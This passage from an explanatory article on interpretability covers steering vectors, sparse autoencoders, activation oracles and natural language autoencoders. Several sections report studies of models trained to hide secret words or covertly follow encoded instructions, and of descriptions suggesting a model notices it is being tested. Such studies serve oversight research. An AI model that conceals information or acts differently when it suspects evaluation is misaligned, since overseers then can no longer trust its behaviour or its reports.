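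Steering along the curve and steering along the straight line end at the same activation, so the straight line works as well if the aim is only to make the model answer "Friday". The curve helps when someone wants an intermediate value or doesn't know how far to go. In Goodfire's example, a model predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, while moving it along a straight line produced garbled images or made the car jump to another place.

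### Between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through the averages for the seven days also passes through points that don't correspond to any day. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it slightly towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for anything the arcs between the days might represent in Llama-3.1-8B and found nothing.

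Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model has a direction for the time of day, but it is almost perpendicular to the circle.

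When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre, so uncertainty doesn't produce points on the arcs between days either. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering at layer 2. The output now changed very little near each day and rapidly in between. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw may therefore be a result of steering at layer 28, where a change in the activation affects the scores of the next words almost directly. (Part of the step pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves, though it doesn't disappear without them.)

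Days of the week are an unusually discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colours would behave the same way. The car's position varies continuously in the training images, and points between the known positions did produce sensible pictures. We can't tell from a curve drawn through a few averages whether the points between them are meaningful.

### Regions with their own directions

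Some researchers have dropped the assumption that a direction means the same thing throughout the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions. Each region k has a centre and ten local directions, so an activation in it is approximately

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the local directions and z says how far to go along each. One region in Llama covers films, and its local directions separate genres. Another covers the word "National", and its directions separate the contexts in which the word occurs. On the imaginary sheet of paper where a step to the right usually meant French but made recipes longer in the lower half, this method could learn both meanings.

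Treating a concept as a region also allows a different kind of steering, which moves each activation part of the way to the region's centre instead of adding the same vector to every activation. The direction of the step then depends on where the activation starts. If the centre is (5, 1), going halfway moves (1, 3) to (3, 2), a step of (2, −1), and moves (5, 5) to (5, 3), a step of (0, −2).

Shafran and colleagues report that steering towards centres beat steering with sparse autoencoder features in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high. Sparse autoencoders also steered poorly in AxBench, so beating them is weaker evidence against single directions than beating difference-in-means would be. The regions also differ between models. Gemma's tend to group uses of the same word, while Llama's mostly group texts on the same theme, so findings about one model's regions may not apply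 to the other's.

### Across texts and languages

The truth probe that fell to 37% accuracy on negated sentences shows that a direction can fail on a new dataset. A 2021 study of BERT, an early transformer, also noted that many directions that seemed to have one meaning everywhere may have it only locally. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering vectors varies substantially from one input to another.

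In a more encouraging test, Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week, and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each version. This reduced the spread to 0.23 radii. Context therefore shifts all seven days together and largely preserves their arrangement, so the difference between Monday and Thursday, for example, is fairly stable even though the activation for Monday varies.

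Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tested how stable the step from a sentence to its negation is across English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. They used three models that turn each sentence into one vector of fixed length, so all sentences lie on a sphere. They measured the step along the sphere from each plain sentence to its negation, then rotated each pair so that the plain sentence landed on the same reference point. The average of the rotated steps predicts where the negation of a new sentence will be.

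When the step was learned in one language and tested in all seven, the predicted vector had an average cosine of 0.788 with the vector of the real negation, ranging from 0.686 to 0.918. Negation did better than politeness and conditional sentences.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a sentence and its negation are already similar. If their cosine similarity were 0.75 to start with, a prediction that scored 0.79 would have captured little of the change. The result also supports a weaker claim than that negation has one direction, because the method rotates the step for each sentence, so the added vector differs from sentence to sentence.

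All of these tests use single sentences or short excerpts. A direction that is stable in them might still drift in a long conversation, which could shift activations much further than sixteen tokens do.

### Ten times a cat

The arcs between the days of the week pass through gaps between real activations, and large multiples of a steering vector lead beyond the region where real activations lie. The forum post *Zoom Out* considers a classifier that should output (1, 0) for pictures of cats and (0, 1) for dogs. Training may never involve the points (10, 0) and (−1, 0), and the post suggests that they probably don't mean "ten times as cat-like" and "the opposite of a cat". On this view, meaning depends on position rather than direction, so a direction may be meaningful in one neighbourhood but become distorted further away. The post offers this as an intuition, without experiments.

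Black, Sharkey and colleagues gave a more exact argument in 2022. Suppose that t is the length of an activation along some direction, and that a later layer scores "cougar" as t and "cheetah" as 3t − 6, or as zero when 3t − 6 is negative. At t = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the network classifies the picture as a cougar. At t = 4 they are 4 and 6, so it classifies the picture as a cheetah. The classification changes because the constant, −6, keeps the cheetah score at zero until t reaches 2. Black and colleagues saw the same change in a real image classifier, which classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up its activation.

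The point t = 2 is a boundary. Between boundaries, no unit in the later layers switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. In many dimensions, the boundaries enclose regions called polytopes. Black and colleagues proposed that a direction keeps its meaning until moving along it crosses many boundaries, which would let researchers work out from the weights how far the meaning holds.

Polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, as predicted. But scaling activations up often changed the class in places with few boundaries. The boundaries seemed to mark only the lower end, near zero, of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. So a researcher who states in advance what a direction means would also have to state how far that meaning extends, and polytopes don't yet provide the upper limit.

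Normalisation in a language model partly answers the question about the cat. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents cats, the second represents everything else in the text, and the next component divides the activation by its length. The activation (1, 5) becomes (0.20, 0.98). If we add ten times the cat vector (1, 0), we get (11, 5), which becomes (0.91, 0.41). If we add a hundred times the vector instead, the result is (1.00, 0.05). The cat coordinate can't rise above 1, so beyond a certain strength, adding more of the vector mainly erases the rest of the text. This may be why Claude 3 Sonnet became worse at answering when researchers strengthened its Golden Gate Bridge vector, and why the strength of the added vector mattered so much in AxBench.

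The meaning of a vector's negative depends on how researchers obtained the vector. If they subtracted the average activation on texts about dogs from the average on texts about cats, the negative points from cats to dogs. If they compared cats with a mixture of other texts, the negative points towards that mixture.

We can calculate the effect at the last layer. Suppose "cat" has the row (2, 0) in the unembedding, "dog" has (1, 1) and "invoice" has (−1, 0). Subtracting ten times (1, 0) from the activation lowers the score of "cat" by 20 and "dog" by 10, and raises the score of "invoice" by 10. The model is then most likely to output "invoice", but only because its row happens to point away from the row for "cat". Even concepts with a natural opposite may not behave as we would hope, as the directions for joy and sadness in Gemma showed.

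The weekday experiments suggest that direction from a central point carries the day's meaning, rather than position alone. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to points all over the circle's plane, from the centre out to twice the normal radius, and concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts also support this, since the position of "Monday" depended heavily on the preceding text, while its direction from the average of the seven days did not.

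## How is meaning found after the fact, and how far can the labels be trusted?

In the studies of Othello and the days of the week, researchers chose the labels beforehand. For most directions in a language model, nobody knows which labels to try. Two groups of methods therefore start from the activations and add labels afterwards. Sparse autoencoders break each activation into parts, which researchers then label one by one. Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Some of the tests these post hoc labels pass provide much weaker evidence than others.

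### Superposition

Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, but texts differ in far more than 4,096 ways. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent this many features by giving them overlapping directions. This can work because any one text has only a few of the features.

A plane, for example, has room for three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

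$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A text with only the first feature gives the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the two false readings. If the text has the first two features, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are still detected at half strength. If it has all three, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

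Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a very large number of features can share the space with little interference, as long as few of them occur together.

Superposition would explain why a single coordinate rarely has one meaning. In the example, all three features change the first coordinate. Superposition also means that researchers can't find the three features by looking for perpendicular axes, because a plane has only two.

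### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions. Its encoder computes one number for each entry in a dictionary, and its decoder adds up the dictionary vectors in those proportions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here h is the activation, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary vectors. In the version that Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe, training minimises

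$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the numbers in f.

The three directions in the plane show why the penalty is necessary. The activation (1, 0) equals a, but it also equals 2a + b + c, because a, b and c add up to zero. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly. Their penalties are λ and 4λ, so training prefers the version that uses only a. (The dictionary vectors need a fixed length. Otherwise training could double the vectors and halve the numbers to escape the penalty.)

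The penalty also makes the feature values slightly too small. For the activation (1, 0), the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, f is 0.9, although the true amount of the feature is 1.

Dictionaries usually have many more entries than the activations they describe have dimensions. The largest that Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, and Ronge and colleagues report that its developers thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger.

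The loss has no term for meaning, so the labels have to come from a separate process. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training would be equally successful if nobody could interpret a single entry.

### How an entry gets its label

Researchers usually start by running the model they are studying on a large collection of texts and saving the passages that activate an entry most strongly. A language model reads these passages and proposes a description as the entry's label. To test the label, researchers give it to a language model, which predicts how strongly new passages will activate the entry. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

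*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test. A language model sees only an entry's label and writes five sentences that should activate the entry and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the entry's average activation is higher on the first five.

A wrong label can pass testing. Suppose an entry responds to quantities, but the texts come mostly from cookery websites, and the entry's strongest passages are "bake for 20 minutes", "add 300 grams of flour" and "heat the oven to 180 degrees". The proposed label is "cooking instructions". New passages from the same websites support this label because most recipe steps contain a quantity. Five newly written cooking sentences produce responses of 4, 4, 0, 4 and 0, where the zeros come from "stir gently" and "season to taste". Five sentences about the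 weather produce only zeros. The label passes because the cooking sentences average 2.4 and the weather sentences average 0.

But the entry responds to a number followed by a unit, so it responds just as strongly to "tighten the bolt to 40 newton metres" and "the patient received 50 milligrams". Someone using it to find recipes would also find repair manuals and medical notes. The two zeros were a sign of this, but comparing averages hides them. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who introduced automated labelling acknowledged that the score can't distinguish what a direction responds to from something that merely accompanies it in the sampled texts.

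A label based on inputs may also fail to describe how the entry affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by amplifying an entry while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think that". They did the same with two randomly chosen entries, then had another language model pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

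They applied both tests to about 10,700 dictionary entries and individual neurons from four models. Labels based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the tokens that an entry promotes usually did better on the output test. The gaps reached 15 to 30%. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

The two kinds of label can differ without either being wrong. One entry responded to passages about bidding and competition, but amplifying it made the model more likely to write "war", apparently because it promotes that word in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war". A researcher who knew only the input label and amplified the entry to get more text about auctions would get text about battles instead.

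Steering is a useful but not always dependable check on a label. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiments with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They could find and steer with features, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also struggled to distinguish features with similar themes.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

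Even a label that correctly describes when an entry responds may not name anything the model computes with. A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations from one layer. Its loss doesn't measure what later layers do with those activations, so the autoencoder may find structure that the model never uses.

Suppose that French adds (3, 0) to an activation and formal style adds (0, 2). A dictionary with one vector for each concept can reconstruct every combination. Formal French, at (3, 2), then needs the values 3 and 2, for a penalty of 5λ. A separate vector for formal French, pointing at (3, 2), needs only the value 3.6, the length of (3, 2), for a penalty of 3.6λ. Training can therefore reduce the loss by adding a vector for the combination, even if later layers use language and style separately. The dictionary might also make the opposite mistake, splitting formal French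 into two concepts when later layers use it as one. We can't tell from the activations alone which description matches the later computation.

Activations also vary in ways that have no effect on later layers. Suppose ten units in an MLP approximate the square of a number x, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, which is the approximation. As x changes, the ten units trace a bent path through ten dimensions. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole path, so it might learn an entry for each bend, with a sensible label such as "x is between 2 and 3". But no later component distinguishes the bends, and the effects of changing the activation along most of these directions would partly or wholly cancel out in the sum.

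There may not be a single best dictionary. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and a dictionary has twelve vectors placed like the hours on a clock. Rotating the vectors and the encoder together by ten degrees leaves the average loss unchanged. Two training runs with different starting weights could therefore produce different dictionaries, neither more correct than the other. The entries researchers find also depend heavily on the texts they use to train the autoencoder. Finding an entry in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has a corresponding unit.

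Interventions provide stronger evidence because they can test whether a definite prediction from the label holds. In an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

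These features came from a transcoder, a substitute network trained to imitate the original model's computation with parts that are easier to interpret. Training on computation instead of on activations alone only partly answers the objection, because a transcoder can also learn entries for combinations or for bends that don't matter. Šekrst and Geld add that the features still belong to the substitute, and that each such analysis takes a lot of human work.

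In tasks whose mechanism is already well understood, selective features can matter less than they seem to. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An autoencoder trained on a late layer had features that responded much more strongly to one name than to others. Removing one such feature reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73. But when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still ranked the correct name higher in 98% of sentences. More selective features tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56).

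This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of sentence, so we can't tell how common the pattern is. In this case, the labelled entries contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it.

### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Checking a label by intervention is also limited, because several vectors may produce the same change in behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) claim in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are "fundamentally non-identifiable", meaning that we can't determine the right vector from the model's behaviour.

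Their argument uses a linear approximation. If we add a small multiple α of the vector v to an activation, the output scores change by about

$$\Delta(\text{scores}) \approx \alpha\,J\,v$$

where J, the Jacobian, records how much each score responds to a small change in each coordinate. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then v and v + $v_0$ have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) produce identical text, though the vectors are 79 degrees apart.

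To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath made steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each vector was the difference in mean activations at the middle layer over 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random vector of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts. Automatic classifiers scored each output for the trait.

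They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A steering vector from a different method, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, gave similar scores, with d always below 0.27. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors were more than 120 degrees apart.

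The tests are much weaker than the claim. The vector v + $v_0$ still contains all of v, so the main result shows that steering still works after a random vector is added, which is not surprising. The length of v also matters, because if v is ten times as long as the random vector, the addition turns it by less than six degrees.

Another test in the paper, which uses random vectors as long as v, counts against the proposed explanation. In Llama, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 119, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 64. Across the ten combinations of trait and model, this extra movement was between 54% and 105% of the movement from steering. The later layers therefore do respond to these perpendicular vectors, but the classifiers didn't register most of that response as a change in the trait.

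Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perpendicular vector disturbs the scores less than replacing v with a random vector does. But replacing v both removes v's effect and adds the random vector's. If these two effects are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives a distance of √(119² + 64²), or about 135, which is close to the measured 137. So this comparison doesn't show that perpendicular vectors are unusually harmless.

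Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that most of the activation space has no effect on the output, based on how activations vary over 200 prompts. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would look unused even if the model used all of it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions that look unused are the ones the Jacobian maps to zero. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect after one prompt may have an effect after another.

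The result for the two sentiment vectors is harder to interpret. Two very different directions may change sentiment in the same way, or the classifiers may have been too coarse to detect much difference between any two interventions.

Despite these problems, we can still conclude that a vector makes a model more formal, but not that it is the only vector that does so or that it contains nothing except formality. The AxBench directions that shared a large component with the rest of their genre were already a reason for this caution.

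### Training a language model to answer questions about activations

Activation verbalisers replace the dictionary with free text. The best-known kind, the activation oracle, comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, with some additional training. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. At an early layer, the researchers add the activation they want to understand, v, to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

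$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), then v is rescaled to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 20) would give the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the activation but not its length, and would miss anything that a network stored only in the length, as the small recurrent networks did with position.

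Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about the text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations.

The main tests used models that hid information. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle that had never been trained on such models named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, where models covertly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

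They also trained models on facts about a hundred fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the prompt didn't contain the answers, so the oracle can't have got them just by reconstructing the text.

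The main weakness, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder at Anthropic in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld describe how it works. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short fragments about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only these fragments and predicts the original activation. The two copies train together to make the prediction as close as possible to the original, so the method needs no questions with known answers.

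Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The scale is the same as for the R² of a probe.

We can calculate this score for the French and English sentences that illustrated difference-in-means. The French activations were (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the English ones were (1, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose the verbaliser writes only "French" or "English", and the reconstructor outputs the average for that language, (4, 1) or (1, 2). Every reconstruction is one unit from the original activation, so the average squared error is 1. The average squared distance of the activations from their overall average, (2.5, 1.5), is 3.5. The score is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

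The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each cover a single layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model, and scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. Real activations vary in far more ways than the toy ones, so reaching this range takes much more than one word.

The verbaliser could get a good reconstruction score by writing nonsense that the reconstructor had learned to decode. To prevent this, the developers first train the verbaliser to imitate Claude's summaries of the text that precedes each activation. During the main training, a penalty keeps its writing close to that starting style.

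The resulting descriptions have led to some useful discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

### How often the descriptions are right

Oracles' accuracy varies a lot between models, layers and ways of asking. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task with twenty possible words, and the oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% using activations from halfway through the model and 41% using those from three-quarters of the way through. When the oracles scored the twenty candidate words instead of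 writing freely, accuracy rose for all four and more than doubled for one. So some errors come from putting the answer into words rather than from missing information.

An oracle's stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In one example, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave 100% confidence to both a correct and an incorrect answer. Asking the same question twenty times worked much better, because 75% of the replies agreed on the correct answer and only 10% on the incorrect one.

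But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes consistently. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found such a mistake. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide a word, then trained oracles on those versions' activations. In the clearest case, oracles trained on a model hiding a particular word named that word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

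The word could still be decoded from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but left it out of its answer. Perhaps the oracles learned to ignore a signal that was present throughout their training. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret. Still, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

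Verbalisers also produce made-up details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), distinguishes descriptions that are too general from descriptions that are wrong. For a sentence about an awards ceremony with a particular host and date, a verbaliser might produce a description that mentions only the ceremony, or one that names the wrong host. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on texts of up to 64 tokens, using the activation at the last token. For Llama-3.1-8B, activation oracles scored 0.38 out of 1 on questions about the main idea and 0.47 on questions about a detail.

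Their own method, which reconstructs the text and then has another model answer questions from it, scored 0.59 and 0.62. But the language model that judged the answers had also supplied the rewards for training this method, and 28% of the method's reconstructions were highly repetitive. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well the new method works, though it is still a useful measure of how much the older ones miss.

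Natural language autoencoders have done well on a test with a known answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for single words in four models and combined them into analogies such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is queen. They gave the results to a verbaliser trained only on ordinary activations. At the best token position, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the target word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

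When the description of one input word alone (such as "woman") never mentioned the target (such as "queen"), the description of the combined vector still named the target 77 to 82% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions follow the arithmetic and that the verbaliser wasn't just associating from that one word. It is less clear that the combined vector specifies "queen" by itself, because the verbaliser is a language model and could infer the word from "royal" and "female".

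### Why identifying an activation is not describing it

In the toy example with French and English sentences, the verbaliser scored 0.71 with the words "French" and "English". Suppose it had instead written "the author is lying" for every French sentence and "the author is honest" for every English one. The reconstructor could learn to turn these phrases into the same two averages, so the score would still be 0.71 even though the descriptions would be false.

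Starting from summaries and penalising changes of style make such an extreme case unlikely, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a subtler version remains. For example, a description might contain two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words in the first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the claim about the model's decision doesn't raise the score, and replacing it with a false one wouldn't lower it unless the new wording made the reconstruction less accurate.

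The developers' own measurements support part of this argument. They deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so truth does affect the score. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject, as one would expect if closeness matters. The effects were noisy, and invented claims did not become rarer during training. The experiment didn't cover claims about what the model was thinking or planning.

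In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) more directly tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. The reconstructor turned two competing descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The activation's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against a copy of itself with one claim changed to something false.

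That second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with both guessing and a success rate above 70%. Denamganaï also assumed that the original descriptions were true. If a claim was already made up before the edit, there was no correct version to prefer. Even so, the contrast with 320 out of 320 is large. The cause doesn't seem to be a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor, because the reconstructions hardly changed when an unrelated model rephrased the descriptions.

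Researchers have tested some descriptions by intervention. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, a description of its activation mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the word in the description corresponded to something that affects the output.

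Šekrst and Geld accept this but attribute it to the intervention rather than to the reconstruction score. They also question how much such an experiment shows about more complicated claims. In another case, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised" changed the model's choices. The developers concluded that the description had revealed one of the model's beliefs. But the result would be the same if the activation held a copy of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain answers.

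The developers are cautious about single descriptions. They acknowledge that the verbaliser can infer things that aren't in the activation, and that nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that caused it. Starting from Claude's summaries may also bias the results. In their experience, general themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them with other methods.

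Anyone can check claims about the input text by reading it. Checking is much harder for the claims that matter most to safety researchers, such as the claim that a model believes someone is testing it. The developers found that descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the test prompts more realistic. Some internal state therefore tracks the difference, but it may only register that a prompt looks artificial, which would produce the same results. Unless someone has deliberately trained the model to have a secret, researchers have no known answer to check the descriptions against.

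## Can the shape of a family of concepts be predicted from text?

For some families of related words, such as the months, researchers can use how often the words appear together in text to calculate the shape that their vectors should form. Unlike dictionary labels and verbalisers' descriptions, this calculation does not depend on recorded activations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* to explain why the months form a circle in language models.

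### The co-occurrence matrix

Suppose we pick a word at random from a large collection of text, then pick a second word from those close to it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of getting the words i and j, and $P_i$ the probability of getting i when we pick a single word. If nearby words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, and its entries measure the departure from this:

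$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

If "ski" and "December" appear together as often as chance would predict, their entry is 0. If they appear together three times as often, it is (3 − 1) / (½ × 4) = 1. If they never appear together, it is −2, and no entry can exceed 2. For moderate values, the entry is close to the logarithm of the ratio to chance. (The logarithm of 3 is 1.10.)

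Simple word-embedding models learn only from these pair counts. Training the best-known one, word2vec, pulls together the vectors of words that appear near each other and pushes apart the vectors of randomly paired words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors would essentially become the logarithm of the pair's ratio to chance. But the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the tens of thousands of words in a vocabulary, so training can only approximate this, and the proof didn't show which approximation training finds.

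Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified word2vec by replacing its loss with a polynomial approximation and choosing convenient weights for the word pairs. They proved that the best d-dimensional vectors for this simplified model come from the d leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$.

An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvectors are those with the largest eigenvalues. If we scale an eigenvector to length one and then multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, we get one coordinate of every word's vector.

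The simplified model, trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, learned much as word2vec does and performed similarly on standard tests. Its loss depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution.

### Four seasons

Take a vocabulary of just the four seasons. Suppose that each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

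$$M^\star = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can check that (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector. The row for winter gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the row for summer gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the other two rows give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The result, (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), is 0.8 times the list we started with. The full set is:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Size of the coordinates |
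|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The other three put winter at (0.63, 0, 0.22), spring at (0, 0.63, −0.22), summer at (−0.63, 0, 0.22) and autumn at (0, −0.63, −0.22). The first two of these coordinates form a square in calendar order. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the square into a saddle.

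We get the same eigenvectors if we replace 1, 0.5 and 0.2 with any a, b and c. The three that matter have eigenvalues a − c (twice) and a − 2b + c, so the numbers determine which part of the shape is largest. If opposite seasons had an entry of 0.5 and neighbouring ones 0.2, the eigenvalues would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The largest coordinate would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, and the square would be smaller. So to predict that the square will dominate, we need to know that co-occurrence depends only on distance around the year and that it falls as the distance grows.

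### From seasons to months and years

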